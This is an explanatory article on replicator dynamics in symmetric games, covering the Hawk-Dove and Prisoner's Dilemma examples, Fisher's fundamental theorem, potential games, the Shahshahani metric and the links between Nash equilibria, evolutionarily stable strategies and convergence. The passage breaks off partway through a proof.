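# Replicator dynamics in symmetric games: when selection converges, cycles or drifts

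## A population playing a symmetric game: the replicator equation

Replicator dynamics are a mathematical model of how the mix of behaviours in a large population changes when individuals whose behaviour earns higher payoffs multiply faster than the rest. The model is the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, which applies game theory to whole populations instead of to two calculating players. An individual's payoff depends on how the others behave. An aggressive animal does well among timid ones and badly among other aggressive ones, so the payoff to aggression falls as it spreads. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Because of it, a population may not settle on a best behaviour, and its mix of behaviours may never stop changing.

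The subject grew out of the question of why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that restraint benefits the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether it could also benefit the individual. They simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings of five fighting styles, and found that a reckless fighter called Hawk did worse in a population of Hawks than an animal that retreated at the first dangerous move. Game theory had until then assumed rational players, but in this version "natural selection replaces reason", as Maynard Smith (1989) wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*

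The 1973 paper defined an evolutionarily stable strategy (roughly, one that no rare mutant can beat once nearly everyone uses it) but gave no equation for how a population's mix of strategies changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) supplied one in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it the replicator equation in 1983, borrowing "replicator" from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who used the word for anything that gives rise to copies of itself and whose properties affect how many copies there are. Researchers in population genetics, ecology, the chemistry of self-copying molecules and animal behaviour had reached the same dynamics independently, as Sigmund (1984) recounts in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*. The replicator equation remains the most widely used equation in the field, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) in *Reconciling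 ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*.

### The game and the population

A symmetric game is a two-player game in which both players have the same strategies and the same payoff matrix, so it doesn't matter which one is called the first player. A fight between two similar animals is symmetric, but a sale is not, because the buyer and seller have different options. With n strategies, the payoff matrix A is n × n, and its entry a_ij is the payoff to a player who uses strategy i against an opponent who uses strategy j. In biology, payoffs measure reproductive success relative to some baseline. Among people, they may be money or anything else that makes others want to copy the player's strategy.

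The standard example is the Hawk-Dove game, a two-strategy simplification of the 1973 contest. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by 4. A Dove displays, and retreats if the opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so its average payoff is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves get 1 each on average.

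| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

In a very large population where each individual always uses one strategy, let x_i be the share that uses strategy i. The list of shares x = (x_1, …, x_n), which add up to one, is the population state. The possible states form a simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The corners of the simplex are the states in which everyone uses the same strategy, and its interior contains the states in which every strategy is present.

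If individuals meet at random, a user of strategy i faces a user of strategy j with probability x_j. The expected payoff to strategy i is then

(Ax)_i = a_i1 x_1 + a_i2 x_2 + … + a_in x_n

and the mean payoff in the population, which weights each strategy's payoff by its share, is x'Ax. In a population with 10% Hawks, a Hawk expects 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7, a Dove expects 0.9, and the mean is 0.98.

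### Two routes to the same equation

Let N_i be the number of individuals who use strategy i, and N the size of the whole population. Suppose that each type grows exponentially at a rate equal to its current payoff. Then

dN_i/dt = N_i (Ax)_i for every i, and therefore dN/dt = N x'Ax

dx_i/dt = d(N_i/N)/dt = x_i ((Ax)_i − x'Ax)

The last expression is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's per-head growth rate equals its payoff minus the population's mean payoff. With 10% Hawks, the Hawks' per-head growth rate is 1.7 − 0.98 = 0.72, so their share rises at 0.072 per unit of time. The Doves' share falls at the same rate because their payoff of 0.9, although positive, is below the mean.

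Taylor and Jonker derived the equation this way. They called exponential growth the simplest hypothesis and added that others might lead to different notions of stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) begins with separate generations. A strategy's share in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the mean fitness. If the shares change only slightly each generation, a differential equation approximates the process. This equation differs from the one above by a factor that changes how fast the population moves but not its path.

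The replicator equation also describes a population in which nobody is born or dies. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, obtains it from imitation. Every so often an individual looks at someone else in the population, perhaps a neighbour, so long as neighbours are a random sample. If the other person earns more, the individual switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap in payoffs. If not, nothing happens. Users of i and j come across each other at a rate proportional to x_i x_j, and all the switching between them runs toward the better-paid strategy, so the net flow from j to i is

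x_i x_j ((Ax)_i − (Ax)_j).

Adding up these flows over every j gives x_i ((Ax)_i − x'Ax), because the shares x_j sum to one. Imitators only need to compare two payoffs; they don't have to know the shares or work out which strategy is best. But the result depends on this particular kind of copying, and other switching rules generally lead to other equations.

### Properties that simplify everything else

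Because x_i multiplies the whole right-hand side, a strategy that is absent stays absent, and the share of one that is present can shrink toward zero but never reach it. If some strategies are missing, the remaining ones follow the replicator equation of the smaller game, so one can study each edge of the simplex as a two-strategy game and each triangular face as a three-strategy game.

Adding a constant to every entry in column j of A does not change the dynamics. Everyone who meets a user of strategy j gets the same bonus, so each strategy's expected payoff and the population mean rise by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, first uses this to set the diagonal of the matrix to zero.

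The operation does change the mean payoff, though. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. As defectors take over, the mean payoff falls from 2 to 1. Subtracting 2 from the column for cooperating opponents and 1 from the column for defecting ones gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The population follows the same path at the same speed, but the mean payoff is now zero at every state, so one cannot tell from the movement of the shares alone whether a population is becoming better or worse off.

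A further property concerns the ratio of two shares:

d log(x_i/x_j)/dt = (Ax)_i − (Ax)_j

The mean payoff cancels out, so a strategy gains on any rival that earns less, even when both earn less than the mean and are losing ground to some third strategy. Many proofs about the replicator equation work by choosing a suitable combination of logarithms and tracking how it changes.

### Rest points and stability

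A rest point is a population state that the dynamics leave unchanged. A state is a rest point if every strategy present earns the same payoff. Each corner of the simplex is a rest point because everyone there plays the same strategy, so copying others changes nothing. A missing strategy might still earn more than the one being played, as a defector would among cooperators. If no missing strategy would earn more than those present, the rest point is a Nash equilibrium, a state against which no strategy earns more than the mean.

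Real populations suffer small disturbances all the time, so it matters what happens next to a rest point as well as at it. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the usual definitions. A rest point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close: however narrow a margin one sets, there is some range of starting states from which the population never leaves that margin. It is attracting if the population converges to it from every nearby state. Asymptotic stability requires both. A marble on a flat table stays where a nudge leaves it, so its original position is stable without being attracting. The opposite combination is also possible in principle, where a population always comes back in the end but may wander far away first. (Terminology varies in older papers. Taylor and Jonker write plain "stable" for convergence from nearby states.)

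The main tool for proving convergence is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction along every path of the dynamics. If it stops changing only at rest points, the population can never return to a state it has left, so it cannot cycle. The equation does not supply a Lyapunov function, and finding one usually takes some ingenuity, but games with two strategies hardly require one.

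### What can happen with two strategies

Let x be the share of strategy 1. With the diagonal cleared, two numbers remain, a = a_12 − a_22 and b = a_21 − a_11, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − (a + b)x).

Here a is the per-head growth rate of strategy 1 when almost everyone uses strategy 2, and b is the same rate for strategy 2 when almost everyone uses strategy 1. So the classification depends only on whether each strategy can grow when rare.

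**Dominance.** In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with cooperation as strategy 1, a = −1 and b = 1. Rare cooperators decline and rare defectors spread. A defector in fact earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator whatever the mix, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators multiplies by about 2.7 in every unit of time. Starting from 1% defectors, the population is half defectors after 4.6 units and 99% defectors after 9.2. Every mixed population ends up at the same corner, and that corner is asymptotically stable. (If one of the two numbers is zero and the other is not, one strategy still takes over, only more slowly near one end.)

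**Bistability.** If a and b are both negative, neither strategy can spread when rare, so the starting state determines which one wins. In one coordination game, people hunt either hare or stag. A hare hunter always gets 2, while a stag hunter gets 3 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. If x is the share of stag hunters, hunting stag has an average payoff of 3x, which exceeds 2 only when x is above two thirds. A population that starts with 70% stag hunters ends with everyone hunting stag, while one that starts with 60% ends with everyone hunting hare and getting 2 instead of 3.

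The threshold can be far more extreme than this. In a coordination game from Sigmund's 2011 chapter, two players get 2 each if both use the better convention and 1 each if both use the worse one, but a player who uses the better convention against someone using the worse one loses 100. The two conventions have equal expected payoffs when 101/103 of the population uses the better one, so the better convention spreads only if more than 98% of the population already follows it.

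Repetition can turn dominance into bistability. In another Prisoner's Dilemma from the same chapter, mutual cooperation pays 10, mutual defection pays 0, and a defector gets 15 from a cooperator, who loses 5. Suppose pairs play it for m rounds on average, and the population contains only unconditional defectors and players of Tit For Tat, who cooperate first and then copy the partner's previous move. Two Tit For Tat players earn 10m each, while a defector gets 15 from a Tit For Tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. When m exceeds 1.5, Tit For Tat earns more than defection if it is common enough. Its share must exceed 1/(2m − 2), which is half the population when m is 2 and about 6% when m is 10.

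**Coexistence.** When a and b are both positive, each strategy grows when rare and the population settles at a mixture. In the Hawk-Dove game with prize 2 and injury cost 4, both numbers equal 1. Writing h for the share of Hawks,

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h).

The share of Hawks rises whenever it is below one half and falls whenever it is above, so every mixed population converges to half Hawks. The product h(1 − h) is a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change, h(1 − h)(1 − 2h)², is never negative and is zero only at rest points. For a general prize G and a larger injury cost C, the resting share of Hawks is G/C, which falls as C rises. At the resting point each animal gets a payoff of 0.5, half of what Doves get in a population with no Hawks.

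The original simulation tells much the same story. In the payoffs that Maynard Smith and Price reported, Hawk got 80 on average against the timid strategy, which they called Mouse, and −19.5 against another Hawk, while Mouse got 29 against Mouse and 19.5 against Hawk. If one drops the other three strategies and applies the replicator equation to these two, Hawks settle at about 57%. (In the full set of five, Hawk fares badly because some opponents fight back.)

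In the fourth case, a = b = 0, the two strategies always earn the same payoff as each other, so every state is a rest point. This can happen even when the payoffs in the game are not all equal. Suppose everyone gets 3 from meeting a user of strategy 1 and 1 from meeting a user of strategy 2, whichever strategy they use themselves. Everyone would earn 3 if the whole population used strategy 1 and only 1 if it used strategy 2, but no individual gains an advantage by using strategy 1, so the shares stay constant. In a finite population, chance would shift the shares, and selection would not bring them back.

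A population with only two strategies cannot cycle under the replicator equation. Its state is a single number, the share playing the first strategy, and whether that share rises or falls depends only on its current value. The share therefore cannot rise through a value and later fall back through it, as a cycle would require, so cycles need at least three strategies.

### The assumptions behind the model

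The derivation requires a very large population, because the shares move smoothly only in that case. Alternatively, one can read x_i as an expected share, averaged over many populations. The derivation also requires random pairing, so that the chance of meeting a Hawk equals the share of Hawks. Animals that fight mostly with relatives or neighbours face a different mix of opponents.

Copying must also be faithful. Taylor and Jonker assume haploid individuals, with a single set of chromosomes, who use one strategy for life and pass it on to all their offspring. Most animals reproduce sexually, but Sigmund's 1984 survey cites work showing that in many important examples the main features of the dynamics still hold under sexual inheritance. The equation also leaves out mutation, which is why absent strategies stay absent. Hofbauer and Sigmund examine a version with a small, constant inflow of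 every strategy, in which the population always moves away from the faces of the simplex into the interior.

The replicator equation also assumes that the game is the only source of differences in growth. Tarnita and Traulsen object that in nature types often grow at different rates even before they interact, and that biologists have applied the equation's predictions to microbes and cancer cells without checking for this. They use the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model in ecology, in which each type has an intrinsic growth rate and gains or loses according to the numbers of each type present. In one of their examples, the interactions have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defectors drive cooperators out when the two types have equal intrinsic growth rates. But if the cooperators' intrinsic rate is 1.5 and the defectors' is 1, both types persist. Solving the equations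 for equilibrium gives a population that is about 18% cooperators.

Whether this problem can be fixed depends on what limits growth. If fitness depends only on the strategies' shares, one can add each strategy's intrinsic growth rate to every entry in its row of A and still use the replicator equation. Adding a constant to a row, unlike adding one to a column, changes the dynamics. If crowding also matters, as in Tarnita and Traulsen's example, the total number of individuals affects which type does better, so no equation in the shares alone can describe the dynamics.

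## When selection climbs a fixed surface, and what that surface measures

Suppose types differ only in their intrinsic growth rates, so whom they meet makes no difference. Every entry in row i of the payoff matrix is then the same number f_i, the fitness of type i. The fittest type wins, and mean fitness rises throughout. Biologists have often pictured selection in general this way, as a climb on a landscape whose height is mean fitness. This picture can fail in games, because the population may climb a surface whose height is something other than the mean payoff, or there may be no surface to climb.

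### Constant fitness

With constant fitness the replicator equation has an explicit solution. Each type grows exponentially, and dividing by the total gives

x_i(t) = x_i(0) e^(f_i t) / (x_1(0) e^(f_1 t) + … + x_n(0) e^(f_n t)).

*Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) shows that solutions have the same exponential form when fitness varies, with f_i t replaced by the fitness that type i has accumulated so far. This is of limited use in a game, because the accumulated payoff depends on the path one is trying to find.

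Write f̄ for the mean fitness. Its rate of change is

df̄/dt = Σ f_i dx_i/dt = Σ x_i f_i (f_i − f̄) = Σ x_i (f_i − f̄)²,

where the last step holds because deviations from the mean average to zero. The result is the variance in fitness across the population. Biologists know this as the simplest version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher stated in 1930. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall, and it stops rising only when all the types present are equally fit.

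Suppose three types with fitness 1, 2 and 3 start at 90%, 9% and 1% of the population. Mean fitness is 1.11 at first, and the variance is only 0.12 because most of the population is of one type. The middle type spreads until the mean reaches 2, its own fitness, after 2.25 units of time. It peaks then at 32% and declines afterward. The variance at the peak is 0.68, so the mean is rising almost six times as fast as at the start. After 5 units the fittest type makes up 94% of the population, so little variance remains and the mean rises slowly.

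### Partnership games

Mean payoff also rises in partnership games, in which both players get the same payoff, so that a_ij = a_ji and the matrix A is symmetric. The classic case comes from genetics. Dawson (2017), in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems*, considers a single gene with several variants, or alleles. Each individual carries two alleles, one from each parent, and its growth rate (births minus deaths) depends on the pair. If we treat the alleles as the players, allele i meets allele j when both end up in the same individual. The growth rate doesn't depend on which parent supplied which allele, so the matrix of growth rates is symmetric.

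Let m stand for the mean payoff x'Ax. Because A is symmetric, a change in the shares enters m twice in the same way, and

dm/dt = 2 Σ (dx_i/dt)(Ax)_i = 2 Σ x_i ((Ax)_i − m)².

Mean payoff therefore rises at a rate equal to twice the variance in payoff among types. Half of the rise comes from the spread of types with higher payoffs, as it would if fitness were constant. The other half arises because a successful type gives its partners the same high payoff it receives, so its spread also raises the payoffs of others on average.

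Suppose that individuals with two copies of allele 1 grow at rate 1, those with two copies of allele 2 at rate 2, and those with one of each at rate 3. When the alleles are equally common, the alleles' payoffs are 2 and 2.5. The mean payoff is then 2.25 and rises at a rate of 0.125, twice the variance of 0.0625. The population settles where allele 1 has a frequency of one third and the mean payoff is 2.33, the highest that any mixture of the two alleles can reach under random mating.

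Selection can take a population to a local peak that is not the highest. Suppose the growth rate is 3 for two copies of allele 1, 2 for two copies of allele 2, and 1 for the mixed pair. A population that starts with 30% of allele 1 then loses that allele and ends up growing at rate 2 instead of 3. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that, in general, a state of a partnership game is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the mean payoff.

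The genetic result can also fail when mutation or recombination is included. Dawson reports that a model with mutation still climbs a fixed surface only if the chance of mutating into a given allele is the same for every parent allele. The mathematician Ethan Akin showed that a population with two recombining genes can cycle even though the fitness of each combination never changes.

### Payoffs received and payoffs conferred

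In most games a player's payoff differs from the partner's, and one has to keep track of both. Let r_i = (Ax)_i be the average payoff that a user of strategy i receives, and let

g_i = a_1i x_1 + a_2i x_2 + … + a_ni x_n

be the average payoff that others get from meeting a user of i. Each payoff that someone receives is a payoff that someone else confers, so both quantities average to m across the population. Differentiating m = x'Ax by the product rule gives

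dm/dt = Σ (dx_i/dt)(r_i + g_i) = Σ x_i (r_i − m)(r_i + g_i) = Var(r) + Cov(r, g).

The mean payoff thus changes at a rate equal to the variance of the payoff received plus the covariance between the payoff a type receives and the payoff it confers. The variance can only raise the mean, but the covariance can raise or lower it, depending on whether types that receive high payoffs tend to confer high or low payoffs on their opponents.

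With constant fitness, type i receives f_i whoever its partner is, so all types confer the same average payoff. The covariance is therefore zero, and the mean payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance. In a partnership game, the payoff a type receives, r_i, equals the payoff it confers, g_i, so the covariance equals the variance and the mean rises at twice the variance. In a zero-sum game, where a_ij = −a_ji, each type confers the negative of what it receives, so the two terms cancel and the mean payoff stays at zero.

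Selection can change a population even when mean fitness stays constant. Suppose that animals differ in strength, and that in each encounter the stronger one gains the difference in strength and the weaker one loses it. This game is zero-sum, so mean fitness is always zero. But a type that is 2 units stronger than another earns 2 more in any population, so the shares follow the constant-fitness solution, with strength as fitness, and average strength rises at a rate equal to its variance. *Indirect genetic effects clarify how traits can evolve even when fitness does not* (Fisher and McAdam, 2019) describes contests between stags in similar terms. Heritable skill at winning spreads, but half of the contestants still lose because their opponents also get better.

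Fisher and McAdam give a version of the formula for inherited fitness that assumes unrelated neighbours and no selection between groups. The change in mean fitness equals the genetic variance in individuals' direct effects on their own fitness, plus the number of neighbours times the genetic covariance between those direct effects and the effects on each neighbour. The same kind of cancellation seems to have occurred in an experiment they describe, where the trait was body mass rather than fitness. Muir and colleagues selected Japanese quail for high body mass over 20 generations and got no increase. The heaviest birds were the ones that kept their pen-mates away from the feed, so breeding from them also bred for smaller pen-mates.

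The covariance can outweigh the variance. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator receives 3x on average and a defector 1 + 4x, so defectors always earn 1 + x more. But people who meet a cooperator get 4 − x more than people who meet a defector. The two terms are

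Var(r) = x(1 − x)(1 + x)²

Cov(r, g) = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)(4 − x).

When half the population cooperates, the variance is 0.56 and the covariance is −1.31, so the mean payoff falls at a rate of 0.75. Their sum is negative at every mixture. If almost everyone cooperates at the start, the mean payoff falls from nearly 3 to 1, even though the better-paid strategy always spreads, as the replicator equation requires.

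Fisher's 1930 statement of the theorem did not mention a restriction to constant fitness, and it started a long dispute. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) splits the change in mean fitness into two sums. The first comes from changes in the types' shares, with fitness held at its current values, and always equals the variance. The second comes from changes in fitness itself, and in a symmetric game it is the covariance above. George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the first sum, and Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards later developed this reading. Under it, the theorem is true in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, but does not predict whether mean fitness will rise. Ewens concluded that the theorem lacks the biological substance Fisher claimed for it.

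Fisher attributed the remaining change to a deteriorating environment, in which he included the competitiveness of other members of the species. This attribution is odd in a symmetric game, because the environment consists entirely of the other players and deteriorates only because selection has changed their shares. The variance therefore correctly measures one part of selection's effect on the mean, but the covariance results just as directly from selection.

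### A surface other than the mean payoff

Although the mean payoff falls in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population is still climbing something. A potential is a function V of the population state whose slope gives the direction of selection everywhere. More exactly, if a small share of the population switches from strategy j to strategy i, V changes by that share times the payoff gap (Ax)_i − (Ax)_j. It follows that

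dV/dt = Σ x_i ((Ax)_i − m)²,

so the potential rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoff received, which Harper presents as the general form of Fisher's theorem. With constant fitness V is the mean fitness. In a partnership game V is half the mean payoff, which is why the mean itself rises at twice the variance.

Every two-strategy game has a potential. The state is a single number x and the payoff gap is a function of x, so integrating the gap from 0 to x gives the potential. The table lists it for the Prisoner's Dilemma above and for the stag hunt and Hawk-Dove games of the previous section.

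| Game | x is the share of | Potential | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperators | −x − x²/2 | 1 + 3x − x² |
| Stag hunt | stag hunters | 3x²/2 − 2x | 2 − 2x + 3x² |
| Hawk-Dove | Hawks | x − x² | 1 − 2x² |

The Hawk-Dove potential is h(1 − h), the Lyapunov function used to prove convergence to half Hawks. The mean payoff could not have been used in that proof, because it rises to 0.5 when Hawks start out too common but falls to 0.5 when they start out too rare.

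In the stag hunt, the mean payoff can fall and then rise along a single path. A population with 60% stag hunters earns 1.88 on average. As stag hunting declines, the mean falls to 1.67 when a third still hunt stag, then rises to 2 once everyone hunts hare. The potential rises throughout. It is higher when everyone hunts hare (0) than when everyone hunts stag (−0.5), although the mean payoff is higher when everyone hunts stag. So a higher peak of the potential does not imply a higher mean payoff. In a two-strategy game with two peaks, the higher peak attracts the wider range of starting states. Here that range is every share of stag hunters below two thirds.

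Yu, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic*, give the height of this surface a meaning in finite populations, where chance also moves the shares. They study two-strategy games under weak selection and compare how likely the population is to reach a state with selection and by chance alone. Over short periods the ratio of the two probability densities is approximately proportional to

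exp( (N w / 2)(V(x) − V(x_0)) ),

where N is the population size, w the strength of selection and x_0 the starting state. The difference in potential therefore measures how strongly selection favours a move from one state to another, regardless of how long the move takes. Yu and colleagues propose the average of this ratio as a replacement for mean fitness as an index of evolutionary progress, since in large enough populations it does not decline.

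A potential and the mean payoff can differ because adding constants to the columns of A changes the mean payoff but not the path. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, subtracting 6 from the payoffs against a cooperator and 1 from the payoffs against a defector gives a matrix with rows (−3, −1) and (−1, 0), which is a partnership game. In the adjusted game, the mean payoff rises from −3 to 0 as defectors take over.

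### Three or more strategies

With more strategies, column constants may not be enough to make the matrix symmetric. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011), in *Decompositions of two player games*, define a symmetric game as a potential game if its matrix is a symmetric one plus a constant for each column. They derive a known test for this, which is that for every three strategies i, j and k

a_ij + a_jk + a_ki = a_ik + a_kj + a_ji.

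Each side of the test contains one entry from each of the three columns, so adding a constant to a column changes both sides by the same amount. The sides are equal in a symmetric matrix, so they remain equal after column constants are added. Conversely, if the equality holds for every triple, subtracting a_1j − a_j1 from every entry in column j, for each j, makes the matrix symmetric.

The condition can also be read as a statement about heights. If everyone starts out using i and j takes over, j's payoff advantage along the way adds up to (a_ji − a_ij + a_jj − a_ii)/2. If there is a potential, this total must equal the difference in height between the two corners. Continuing from j to k and from k back to i returns the population to its starting height, so the totals for the three steps must sum to zero. The diagonal entries cancel in this sum, leaving the condition on triples.

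Rock-paper-scissors fails the test. With a payoff of w for a win and −l for a loss, one side of the equation is −3l and the other is 3w, which cannot be equal when w and l are both positive. If a fixed surface existed, the population would rise by (w + l)/2 on each leg of the trip from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, yet it would have to end at the height where it started.

Only the triples that include one chosen strategy need to be checked, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 separate conditions. There are none for two strategies, one for three and 36 for ten, so a large game with arbitrary payoffs will almost never have an exact potential. However, Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that every symmetric game is the sum of a potential game and a combination of rock-paper-scissors games on triples of strategies, and they expect the dynamics to stay close to those of the potential part when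 the rock-paper-scissors part is small.

For rock-paper-scissors with w = 2 and l = 1, the potential part is a partnership game in which both players get 0.5 when they choose different strategies. Its mean payoff is highest when all three strategies are equally common. The other part is rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1.5 and a loss −1.5. This part has no potential and is not small, so a surface alone cannot determine the paths.

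### The distance that makes selection steepest ascent

A potential determines which directions are uphill, but which of them is steepest depends on how we measure distance between population states. With ordinary Euclidean distance, steepest ascent would change each strategy's share at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average of all the strategies' payoffs, however rare or common each strategy was. A strategy that nobody used could then start to grow, which cannot happen under the replicator equation.

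The mathematician Siavash Shahshahani introduced a distance that fits. If the shares change by small amounts v_1, …, v_n, which must sum to zero, the squared length of the step is

v_1²/x_1 + v_2²/x_2 + … + v_n²/x_n.

Dividing by x_i gives more weight to changes in the shares of rare types. With two types, the same small shift in shares is about five times as long when one type is at 1% as when both are at 50%.

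To find the steepest step, one chooses the v_i that give the largest gain Σ v_i (Ax)_i among all steps of a fixed small length. The solution has v_i proportional to x_i times the payoff (Ax)_i minus some constant, and since the v_i sum to zero, that constant has to be the mean payoff m. So the best direction is

v_i ∝ x_i ((Ax)_i − m),

which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. In the genetic case, where the potential is half the mean fitness, Dawson obtains from this the principle of Motoo Kimura that selection maximises the rate of increase in average fitness.

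The Shahshahani metric also arises in statistics. Harper identifies it with the Fisher information metric, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, explains steepest ascent in this metric as the largest gain for a given Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one could tell the old distribution from the new one using random samples. A rise from 1% to 2% is easier to detect in a sample than a rise from 50% to 51%, and it counts as a longer step in this metric.

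Baez proves that the population's squared speed in this metric equals the variance in fitness. The proof does not require a potential, so the result holds in rock-paper-scissors as in any other game. The population moves faster the more the payoffs differ, but Baez notes that this change is not necessarily progress.

Calculating the steepest step doesn't require a potential. At each state, selection moves a rock-paper-scissors population in the direction that gains most at current payoffs. But the payoffs change as the population moves, and the small gains don't add up to the height of any single surface.

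In *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) use the same metric to separate the two kinds of motion in games where each player has their own mix of strategies. They split any finite game into a potential part and a harmonic part. In the harmonic part, the incentives to move toward and away from each combination of strategies sum to zero. Under the replicator equation, a purely potential game converges, while almost every path in a purely harmonic game returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The equation for a game with both parts is the sum of the equations for each part, but its paths are not sums of their paths, so a game with a large share of each may not behave like either type.

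## Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and convergence

Few games with three or more strategies have a potential, so one usually can't predict where a population will go by finding a maximum of the potential. Instead, one can check from the payoffs alone whether anyone in a given state could do better by switching strategies. In many games selection leads to the state that passes this check, but in others the population never reaches it.

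### Equilibrium conditions

At a Nash equilibrium z, no strategy earns more than the mean payoff, so (Az)_i ≤ z'Az for every i. A mixture earns a weighted average of its strategies' payoffs, so y'Az ≤ z'Az for every mixture y. The equilibrium is strict if every y other than z earns less against z than z does. Strategies present at an equilibrium all earn the same payoff, so a strict equilibrium can contain only one strategy. Everyone hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, because a lone hare hunter gets 2 instead of 3. Half Hawks and half Doves is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one, because Hawks, Doves and every mixture of the two get 0.5.

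The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) starts from a population in which everyone uses z, which may involve choosing at random. A small share ε then switches to some other strategy y. If the users of z earn more than the users of y whenever ε is small enough, and this holds for every possible y, then z is an ESS. Since almost all opponents still use z, payoffs against z come first, and payoffs against y only break ties:

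y'Az ≤ z'Az for every y, and if the two sides are equal for some y ≠ z, then z'Ay > y'Ay.

The first condition makes z a Nash equilibrium. A strict equilibrium has no ties to break, so it is always an ESS.

An equivalent condition is more useful for the dynamics. Together the two groups make up a population with state x = (1 − ε)z + εy, and its mean payoff lies between theirs. The users of z therefore earn more than the users of y exactly when they earn more than the mean, so z is an ESS if and only if

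z'Ax > x'Ax for every x near z, other than z itself.

In the Hawk-Dove game, an individual that plays Hawk half the time earns 1.5 − 2h in a population with a share h of Hawks, where the mean payoff is 1 − 2h². The difference is 2(h − ½)², which is positive unless h = ½, so the even mixture is an ESS.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory is a set of four facts connecting Nash equilibrium with the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that none of the converses holds.

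1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. No strategy earns more than the mean there, and the payoffs of the strategies present average out to the mean, so each of them earns exactly the mean. The converse fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a population of cooperators is at rest although a defector would earn more.

2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable. All the other strategies earn less than the common one by some margin. They still earn less when the shares change slightly, so they die out. The converse fails in the Hawk-Dove game, where the even mixture attracts every mixed population but is not strict.

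3. If a path starts with all strategies present and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a strategy earned more than the mean at the limit. Once the population was close enough, that strategy would always beat the mean by at least some fixed margin, and its share would grow exponentially forever, which is impossible. For the converse, *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* uses a game in which A and B do equally well against A, but B does better against B. If two B players get 1 each and every other pairing pays nothing, a population of A players is at a Nash equilibrium. But B earns more than A in every mixed population, so no mixed population converges to A.

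4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If a missing strategy would earn more than the mean, then even a minute share of it would grow until the population had moved some fixed distance away. In the stag hunt, a population with two thirds stag hunters is at a Nash equilibrium, since everyone gets 2, but the slightest change in the shares sends it toward one corner or the other.

A population that settles must therefore be at a Nash equilibrium (provided it started with every strategy present), but nothing in the theorem guarantees that it settles. The problem is not a shortage of equilibria. Hofbauer and Sigmund prove that every symmetric game has at least one, using the version of the replicator equation with a small inflow ε of every strategy. By a fixed-point theorem, this version has a rest point z with all n strategies present. At that point

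(Az)_i − z'Az = nε − ε/z_i < nε,

so no strategy beats the mean by as much as nε. As ε shrinks to zero, such rest points accumulate at a state where no strategy beats the mean at all. Yet in rock-paper-scissors with losses larger than wins, the only Nash equilibrium is the even mixture, and every other mixed population moves away from it.

### Why an ESS attracts

If z is an ESS, a population that starts near z does converge to it. The proof follows a weighted sum of the logarithms of the shares, with the ESS supplying the weights:

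L(x) = z_1 log x_1 + … + z_n log x_n.

The logarithm of x_i changes at the rate (Ax)_i − x'Ax. Since the weights sum to one,

dL/dt = Σ z_i ((Ax)_i − x'Ax) = z'Ax − x'Ax.

The right-hand side is the payoff to strategy z minus the population's mean payoff. If z is an ESS, this difference is positive for every nearby x, so L rises along every nearby path. Because the logarithm is concave, L has its maximum at x = z, so the population converges to z.

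One can also measure how far the population has left to go. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the population from the ESS is

D(z‖x) = Σ z_i log(z_i/x_i),

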